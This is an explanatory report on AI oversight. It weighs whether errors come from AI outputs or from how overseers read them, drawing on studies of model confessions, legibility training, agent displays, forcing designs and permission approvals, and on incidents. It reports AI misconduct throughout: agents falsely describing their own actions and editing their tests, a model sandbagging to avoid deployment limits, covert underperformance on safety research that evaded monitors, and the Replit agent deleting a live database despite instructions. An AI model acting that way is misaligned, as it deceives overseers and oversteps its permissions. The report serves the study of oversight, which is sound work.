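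The 28% figure probably overstates how much readers are to blame. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by how often the model answered each question correctly over up to 50 attempts. Participants saw only one response, which didn't include this rate. If they couldn't tell a question that the model gets right 95% of the time from one that it gets right 55% of the time, they couldn't adjust their trust to match.

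Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between a participant's first answer and the AI's, using the participant's stated confidence and the model's record on that question. For GPT-4o, the rule would have raised accuracy by 2.6 points. For Llama, it was 1.4 points less accurate than the participants, probably because they had read the model's reasoning, which the rule did not use, and could sometimes tell that it was bad.

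People don't always use AI too little. In a question-answering study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people working alone got slightly more than a third of the answers right. In teams with AI systems, only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI responses. The teams got 81.7% right, compared with about three quarters for a benchmark that picked the best AI on each team. People seem to have recognised many correct answers that they couldn't have produced themselves.

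### Why the studies divide the blame differently

The programmers accepted too much of the agent's work, while the radiologists made too little use of the AI. This difference may come from how easily each group could get its own evidence. A radiologist sees the X-ray whatever the AI predicts, and the ChatBench participants had already committed to an answer before they saw the model's. A programmer who doesn't investigate further has only the agent's code and a passing check. People in all three experiments may have relied too heavily on the evidence that was easiest to get.

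The study designs also limit how much of a failure can be attributed to the system. Dissanayake and colleagues planted the defects and traced only how participants responded to them. The agent didn't warn participants that it hadn't tested any refunds. If it had, more of them would probably have tried one, so the 43 failures were partly errors in the agent's message too. Agarwal and colleagues took the AI's predictions as given and compared radiologists with an ideal reader, so they could attribute any gap only to the radiologists. In the study by Bean and colleagues, both the participants and the system could lose information.

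The intended readers also differed in what they could check. A patient with no medical training may be unable to tell which of two suggested conditions is right, while most programmers could have tested a refund in a minute or two. The fault with back-to-back classes is more like the medical case, because even people who could program missed it in 11 of 12 attempts.

Even within one study, the share of the loss assigned to each fault can depend on which fault is assumed to be fixed first. In the medical experiment, at most about half of the relevant conditions that came up in conversation reached the final answer. If the models had done as well in conversation as they did when asked directly, and participants had still kept half, success would have risen from about 34% to 48%, a gain of 13 points. If participants had instead kept every relevant condition the models mentioned, the gain would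 have been 34 points. Bringing the models' performance in conversation up to the level they reached when asked directly would then have added another 26. The conversations therefore account for either 13 or 26 of the 60 points lost, depending on the order.

The order matters much less for the programmers. They repaired the defect in 26 of the 35 tasks where they produced evidence of it. If they had produced such evidence in the other 34 tasks and repaired defects at the same rate, they would have repaired about 25 more. Preventing all five misreadings would have added only about four repairs. The people who never found the evidence may have been less skilled at using it, but even at half the success rate, better-aimed checks would have prevented about three times as many failures as better reading of the results.

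## Trials of clearer messages and more careful reading

If overseers accept fewer wrong outputs after a company rewrites its agent's reports, the old reports contributed to the errors. The way overseers were reading contributed if they accept fewer after the company makes them write down their own answer first.

This inference has a limit, because a remedy on one side can make up for a fault on the other. For example, moving a warning from page 40 to the first line helps people who stop reading early, and an overseer who reruns every test can make up for a report that falsely says the tests passed. Suppose that, of 100 wrongly approved tasks, clearer reports alone would prevent 50 errors, more careful reading alone would prevent 40, and the two together would prevent 60. The remedies then overlap on 30 errors that either alone would prevent, and a trial of one remedy can't show whether to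 attribute those 30 to the reports or to the readers.

It also matters whether the new message adds facts or only rearranges them, because only added facts could help an ideal reader.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get a model to disclose facts missing from its answer. After the model answers, it is asked for a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubtful judgement calls. During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and receives additional reward for admitting it.

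OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, rule-breaking and made-up facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it confessed. It would mean that the model failed to confess about one failure in nine if it broke instructions in 40% of cases, but almost half if it did so in only 10%.

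The model might learn to fool whatever judges its confessions. In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" after a sentence regardless of its real length. The judge got worse at spotting these failures in the answers, but the confessions, which the same judge scored, became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

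Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, attribute this to how easy an admission is to check. If an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, the trick earns more reward on average. A model that admits to the trick can point to the line of code, so a judge will usually accept the admission. Admitting the trick then earns more reward than denying it, as long as the judge would reject a fair number of false denials.

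The argument is weaker for faults that the judge can't find. To reject a false denial, the judge has to discover the fault without help, which may be as hard as checking the original answer. If the judge accepts nearly every denial, the reward gives the model little reason to confess. The model could also confess to something trivial and leave out the serious fault.

A model also can't confess to mistakes it hasn't noticed. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed failures came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model didn't realise it had made. An agent that miscounted the files in a folder would probably repeat the wrong number in its confession, but a detector that compares reports with logs could still catch the mistake.

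Barak and colleagues then compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because even before training the model rarely accused itself of anything. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say so outright and less likely to say it was unsure. But confessions seemed to get worse after training in one test, where the model was told that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of these cases the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit.

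Confessions were often less useful than reasoning text for detecting whether a hint had influenced an answer, although they helped in some tests. This is unsurprising, since a confession reports whether the model followed its instructions, and using a hint may not violate them. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer honestly about a problem when asked but not mention one that nobody thought to ask about.

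Training models to admit factual errors may also make them more honest about other things. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. When these models were later given a hidden aim in sabotage tasks and questioned about it, they were more likely to reveal the aim, even under pressure to conceal it.

The effect on the quality of the main answers is less clear, and OpenAI's post gives no figure for any loss. The two outputs are scored separately, but the same model weights produce both, so training one could still affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) raises this possibility and avoids it by putting the honest reporting in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the model does its main work.

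Yang and colleagues similarly suggest scoring a coding agent's work and its report separately. To test the scoring, they would pair the same work with an overstated report, an accurate one and one full of needless hedges. The work should get the same score each time. They include the hedged report because an agent that loses marks only for false claims could do well by saying very little. Nobody has yet tested whether training on such scores would slow the agents' work.

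These trials show that training can make a model's message more complete, which is necessary for reducing message errors. None of them gave an overseer a confession to read, so they don't measure how many bad decisions a more complete message would prevent. A busy person may skim a list of 20 instructions and miss the one the model reported breaking.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

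Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested their remedy on people in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model to solve school mathematics problems by rewarding only correct answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Their task and time limit hadn't changed, so the solutions must have caused most of the decline.

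The researchers then trained two models against each other. A large one, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learns to predict which are correct. In its "helpful" role, the prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In its "sneaky" role, it earns one for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing. The verifier then trains again on a mixture that includes the new solutions, and the next round begins. If v is the verifier's verdict, the ideal result is

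v = 1 for every solution by the helpful prover, all of them correct, and v = 0 for every incorrect solution by any prover.

The first condition is called completeness and the second soundness. Real models only approximate them.

Over the rounds, contractors got faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those the model wrote before any of this training, and more often correct. The small verifier had apparently stood in for a person in a hurry. Training worked with a verifier about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by computing power, but legibility was poor when the verifier was ten times smaller than that or as large as the prover.

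The sneaky prover also improved, making subtler mistakes that contractors got worse at spotting, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot with design flaws. The method therefore also produces a model that is better at deceiving people, and developers would have to keep that model out of use.

Legibility also reduced accuracy, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". The checkable model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only on correctness. Suppose an overseer gains one point for each correct answer she accepts and nothing for an answer she rejects. If she accepts all 100 answers from the more accurate model, she gets 80 points minus the harm done by 20 wrong answers. If she accepts only the correct answers from the checkable model, she gets 60. Even with this perfect sorting, the checkable model is better only if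 each wrong answer does more than one point of harm.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid most of this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems. The other, the translator, rewrites each solution in a checkable form while keeping the same answer. If the original answer was wrong, the translator loses reward for making it look convincing. On 1,024 test problems, the solver's original solutions were right 57.0% of the time and the translated ones 56.9%. A model trained with a version of the older method was right 22.3% of the time.

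Kim and Lee acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to the older method, because its model had to write the checkable solution straight away, while the translator started from a finished one. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, and report only that the text generally became shorter and better structured.

A translation is also a poor guide to how the solver reached its answer, so it can't show whether a hint influenced it.

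### Displays of an agent's steps

Changing how an agent's work is displayed is meant to make the record easier to use without changing the work itself. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three small studies of this approach, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the last study, each participant judged four answers using a standard list of the agent's steps and four using a new interface that set out requirements and assumptions and linked them to the evidence. Half of the answers were wrong. The published averages imply the counts below.

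| Measure | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers noticed | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when noticing a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People noticed the same number of wrong answers with either display, so the new display's small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. With the new display, people were faster by 0.65 standard deviations when they noticed an error, but with so few participants this could be chance. When they missed an error, they were more confident in their mistake by 0.85 standard deviations, and the margin of error only just excludes zero. Measuring only speed and confidence would have made the new display look like a success.

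One reason may be that the researchers built the list of requirements from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick beside it, which repeated the error in the agent's message more prominently. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which would have reduced any difference between the displays.

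In an earlier study in the series, people noticed 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements. The two designs were tested on different tasks, so the errors may have been easier to spot in the tasks with the list. People also took longer with the list, about 525 seconds per task compared with 391. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct result, because the agent can still misread a price at the last step.

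In the first study, an error in the agent's message could combine with an error in reading it. Participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants overlooked the estimate, and the other three noticed it but still didn't get the right answer.

### Tools that mark errors in reasoning text

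*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that looks for mistakes in long reasoning text. It splits the text into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It checks factual claims against web search results and translates inferences into formal logic, so that a program can test whether they follow. The display marks suspected errors in red and draws lines to the later steps that rely on them.

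The researchers tested the detector, ReasonDiag, on 13 reasoning texts with 1,171 checkable sentences. It found 80.1% of the errors, but only 30.6% of the sentences it flagged contained errors. Asking GPT-5 whether each sentence contained an error found 65.8% of the errors, and 43.2% of the flagged sentences contained one. In a text with 20 errors, ReasonDiag would find about 16 and raise about 36 false alarms, while the simpler method would find about 13 and raise about 17. Finding three more errors may be worth 19 more false alarms in medicine, but probably not for someone checking a restaurant recommendation.

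Sixteen people then tried the tool on two examples. One, a mathematics undergraduate, followed the red lines back through 97 steps of arithmetic to a place where the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing it. Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors. The study had no comparison group reading the plain text and didn't report how many errors people found. The ratings are weak evidence that the tool improves oversight, given that confidence rose with the agent display but detection didn't.

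### Making people think before they accept an answer

Designs that force people to stop and think are called cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested three of them on 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested replacements but misidentified the high-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation at once. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or choose their own answer, depending on the design.

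| Share of people who picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing groups followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw its suggestion immediately. The suggestion and explanation were the same, so the difference must come from what people did with them or whether they asked for them at all. This is good evidence of reading errors. Forcing recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points that people had lost by seeing the wrong suggestion.

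Forcing didn't improve results overall. Judging from the averages, people did slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right (roughly 67% compared with 72%), and the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Whether forcing is worthwhile therefore depends on how common and serious the AI's errors are. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who most liked or trusted a system tended to do worse when it was wrong.

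Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forced questions on longer work. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, a second had to answer what-if questions about changing a step, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The group asked only about assumptions over-relied on the AI least, but the difference was significant only against the what-if group. No set of questions clearly reduced over-reliance compared with having none. Participants still rated the what-if questions as more helpful.

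A further analysis adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. It links the assumption questions to less accurate reviews than no questions, even though the participants who got those questions had the highest raw accuracy. It also reverses the raw ranking of the tasks, so someone may have coded right and wrong backwards. If so, the corrected result would favour the assumption questions, but a direct comparison in the same analysis still found no significant difference between asking them and asking none. It is safest to treat their benefit as unproven.

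Another way to prompt thought is to withhold part of the explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In tasks like these, where people can check an explanation directly, seeing the missing part seems to have helped more than having to work it out.

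### Training overseers

Forcing designs change what people do while the designs are in use. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested them within single sessions. Someone who has to answer the same question before every approval may soon answer it without thinking, as people do with cookie notices.

The effects of training might last longer, but the evidence for training is weak, because the programmers in the silent-defect experiment may have improved between rounds through practice. A convincing trial would train half of a group of overseers, test everyone on the same outputs, and test them again months later on kinds of error the training hadn't covered.

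### Which side gains more

The largest effect on decisions, measured in standard deviations, came from making people read more carefully. Forcing raised the rate of correct choices by 0.66 standard deviations when the AI was wrong, while the new agent display raised accuracy by 0.18 across all cases. But the two figures cover different cases, and people in the meal experiment had more room to improve. They started at 8%, while those judging the agent's answers already noticed more than half of the errors.

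The displays are also a poor test of what better messages can do, because they mostly rearranged what the agent had already recorded. Wording matched to the model's confidence did add information, and it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Confessions could add much more, but their results are counts of honest admissions, and the effect on decisions can't be worked out without knowing how overseers respond. The legibility trial measured human judgement, but with a 45-second limit, so its results would overstate the benefit for anyone with more time.

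The experiments on partial explanations come closest to directly comparing clearer messages with more careful reading, because the same people could have gained from extra information or from extra thought. The fuller message did better in those experiments. In the meal experiment, however, people had a full explanation of a wrong suggestion, and making them look at the plate helped.

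## Evidence from workplaces and accidents

Overseers at work have more to lose than participants in an experiment, but nobody has a list of the errors that got past them.

### What developers rely on

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with 17 developers, held in July and August 2025, about how they supervise coding agents. All of them used agents for work at least weekly, and 12 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Instead, they reviewed the finished work, relying on four shortcuts.

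Some developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. One looks at the plan, objects to anything that seems wrong and doesn't care what happens in between. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Developers also skimmed, for example by checking the names and inputs of new functions without reading the code inside. They trusted agents more in areas they knew less about. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". More careful reading wouldn't have helped much, because the developer didn't know enough Go to judge the code.

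The first two shortcuts depend on assumptions that often fail. Agents depart from their plans, and the comparison of plans with logs found that when they do, their reports tend to resemble the plan. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that if an agent can run the checker while it works, a passing score doesn't show that it built what the user asked for. Ferris and Bonilla point out that agents may also change their own tests. One of the interviewed developers would be happy never to look at the code again, but only if people took full responsibility for the tests.

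The researchers describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and the amount of code supports this view. Ferris and Bonilla cite a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. If careful review covers 400 lines an hour, reading all of that would take 25 to 50 hours a week, so leaving most of it unread is not a checking error.

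The interviewed developers matched their effort to the stakes. They let agents run freely on prototypes, while one who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line. But reviewers can still choose the wrong part to read. The agent's plan is a poor choice for someone with only a minute. In the billing example, the list of changed files would have been more useful.

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) is more reassuring. It draws on observations of 13 experienced developers and a survey of another 99, and concludes that professionals don't "vibe code", which roughly means letting an agent write software without controlling how. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since a developer can steer an agent closely during planning and still accept the result because the tests passed.

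Test results also make it hard to tell who has read the code. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), ten experienced developers completed programming tasks with GitHub Copilot and then answered questions about what they had built. One passed 112 of 136 tests but scored zero for understanding, and admitted to not really looking at any files. Four others averaged 104.5 tests passed and 10.8 out of 14 for understanding. A manager who saw only the test results would have ranked the first developer slightly above the average of the other four. On these tasks the manager might even have been right, since the problems caused by not understanding code appear later, when the tests turn out to have missed something or the code has to change.

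Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. Some agents appeared to have completed a task but had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The laboratory's staff found these faults because evaluating agents was their research, so they had time to read the logs. A biologist who only wanted the result would have had much less reason to check the logs.

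### How often users meet false reports

A study of a few dozen developers can't show how common a problem is. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model picked out 6,623 descriptions of an agent doing its job in a way the user hadn't wanted, and sorted them into 23 categories.

In 17.3% of these descriptions, the agent had misrepresented something. In 10.3%, it gave a false account of its own actions. One user, for example, found that an agent hadn't updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. In the other 7%, the agent misrepresented the state of files and services, the tools it had, or the sources it cited.

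These figures are shares of complaints, so they don't conflict with the audit that found a false claim in 37% of reports from real coding sessions. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was about agents that kept running without making progress, a problem that is easy to notice.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 people who use agents often. When asked to recall a time an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying. Each participant then read descriptions of five categories of failure and said whether they had experienced them. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery and apology had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Thirteen of 17 had used an agent that sounded more certain than it should have. Neither the unprompted memories nor the number of Reddit complaints showed any relation to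 how many people had experienced a failure. A company that asks its staff an open question about problems with agents will therefore probably get a misleading answer.

The participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it was to notice. They generally rated the more serious categories as harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. False accounts of the agent's actions were among the serious failures that are hard to notice.

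People rated a failure as easier to notice if they had experienced it than if they could only imagine it. Those with experience may have learned what to look for. But they could rate only the cases they had noticed, so the survey can't show how many false reports they missed.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Coding agents often stop to ask permission before they run a command. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them, although it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe.

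A high approval rate alone is very weak evidence of careless reading, because it can simply mean that most requests are harmless. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that an automated reviewer at OpenAI approved about 99% of real requests. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will still approve 990.

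| Reviewer | Dangerous requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects only the dangerous ones | 10 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99% |
| Also rejects some harmless ones | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Misses every dangerous one | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 97% |

The second and third reviewers have the same approval rate, but one catches every dangerous request and the other catches none.

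Users reject agents' plans much more often, 39% of the time. They clearly don't approve everything they are shown, but the higher rate doesn't show that they read plans more carefully. A user can reasonably reject a safe, correct plan because they prefer a different way of doing the job.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic describes in the same article. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The command was visible on the screen, so approving it was a reading error for anyone who knew enough to recognise the danger. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

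That decline fits approval fatigue. It could also partly reflect who was left, if people who click quickly get through more requests. The overall catch rate may also be lower than it would be in real use, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had no data to lose. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But these objections probably don't explain most of the 910 approvals.

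The value of reading every request depends on how rare the dangerous ones are. If reading one takes ten seconds and one in 1,000 is dangerous, reading them all is worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than about three hours. If one in 100,000 is dangerous, the mistake would have to waste more than about 280 hours. Deleting a company's main database could easily waste that much time, but most other accidents on a developer's laptop would not.

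Many users have stopped seeing most of the requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% figure therefore leaves out many of users' decisions about what to allow.

Users who let an AI agent run without approving each step may still be supervising it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when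 something goes wrong. That strategy is reasonable for mistakes users can see and undo, but it offers little protection against a command that deletes data in a second. The study also doesn't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

Over time, reading less may also make people worse at it. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get, which leaves them least prepared when they have to take over.

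### The lamp at Three Mile Island

Investigators have examined accidents with older automated systems far more thoroughly than anything involving AI agents. In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed to release pressure, but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted.

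During the Three Mile Island accident, a lamp in the control room seemed to show that a valve had closed. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the lamp showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The plant had installed it because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, but it didn't show what operators most needed to know, which was whether the valve had actually closed. Coding agents create the same problem when they report an intended change as a completed one.

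The Commission also faulted the operators for relying on the lamp and not heeding other signs that the valve was open, such as a high temperature in the pipe beyond it, which they put down to a leak they already knew about. The Commission called their training deficient. They had never been specifically trained on the dangers of cooling water reaching its boiling point in the core, as it then did.

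Other investigators had concluded that operator error was the fundamental cause, because the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor in that case, but thought that this didn't address the fundamental causes. Both views can be right, because better decisions would have prevented the damage, and a lamp connected to the valve itself would have made those decisions much more likely.

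A clearer case of misreading came fourteen seconds into the same accident, when an operator saw that the emergency pumps were running but missed two lights showing that closed valves were blocking the water. Physics Today quotes the Commission's finding that a yellow maintenance tag covered one light and that nobody knows why he missed the other. Unlike the lamp, both lights were correct. The operators took eight minutes to realise that the valves were closed and open them, though this delay made little difference to the outcome.

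### "Malfunction 54"

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for the wrong kind of beam and quickly corrected it. Because of a software fault, the correction left the machine wrongly set up. It delivered a huge dose, stopped, and displayed "Malfunction 54". The only explanation at the clinic was a sheet that defined this as "dose input 2". A technician from the manufacturer later testified that it meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The screen also showed that only 6 of the 202 prescribed units of radiation had been delivered, a false reading that appeared because the overdose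 had overwhelmed the sensors.

The operator was used to the machine stopping for harmless reasons. She pressed the key to continue, and the patient received a second overdose. She couldn't see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

One part of the message was false and the other was meaningless to anyone at the clinic, so it would be hard to call this a reading error. The US Food and Drug Administration noted that the operator's manual didn't explain the malfunction codes, and that nothing supplied with the machine indicated they could mean danger to a patient. Even an operator who read the display perfectly and believed it would have concluded that the patient had received too little radiation, and might well have continued too.

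Three weeks later, the same operator saw the same message with another patient. The message was no clearer than before, but this time the intercom was working and she heard a loud noise and the patient moaning, so she went in at once instead of pressing the key. She also remembered exactly what she had typed, which allowed the hospital's physicist to reproduce the fault.

### The Replit database

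In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. Although he had told it to make no further changes without permission, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. When he questioned it, the agent admitted the deletion but said the data was gone for good because the system couldn't restore an earlier version. Lemkin tried to restore one anyway, and it worked.

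The statement about recovery was a message error, and one quick check showed it was false. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt by hand a database that he could have restored. The incident also shows that an agent's admissions of failure can't always be trusted. The contradicted reports in AgentSWE all made the agent's work sound better than it was, but this one made the damage sound worse. The agent may have stated a guess as fact because it didn't know what Replit's software could do.

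No one reading the agent's messages could have prevented the deletion, because the agent didn't ask first. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would keep development databases separate from live ones. The public account comes from Lemkin's posts and the company's response, so it is much less reliable than the findings on Three Mile Island or the Therac-25.

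### Failures that nobody reports

All of these accidents came to light because something visibly went wrong, but poor work that looks like an honest attempt can go unnoticed. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed this. The gap was clear when OpenAI compared the model's results on matched tasks, which an overseer with only one piece of work to judge can't do.

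Accident reports also make overseers look worse than they are. Suppose a misleading display appears 100 times and operators see through it 95 times. Only the other five cases, in which the operator believed the display, can lead to an accident. Nobody investigates the uneventful shifts, so someone who studied only the accidents would find a mistaken operator every time and could easily conclude that operators never catch such faults.

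While the valve at Three Mile Island was open, the operators had a plausible explanation for the high temperature, a lamp that seemed to show the valve was closed, and more than 100 alarms going off within minutes. Hindsight makes the temperature look like an obvious clue, but whether the operators should have worked out that the valve was open depends on how the evidence looked before anyone knew.

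Investigators could test this by showing the same displays and alarms to trained operators who don't know the outcome. If most of them also miss the open valve, it makes little sense to blame the people who were on shift. The same test would be easy to run for AI agents, because their reports and logs survive. A company could put the report that preceded a failure into another overseer's ordinary queue, with the live systems disconnected, and see whether she approves it.
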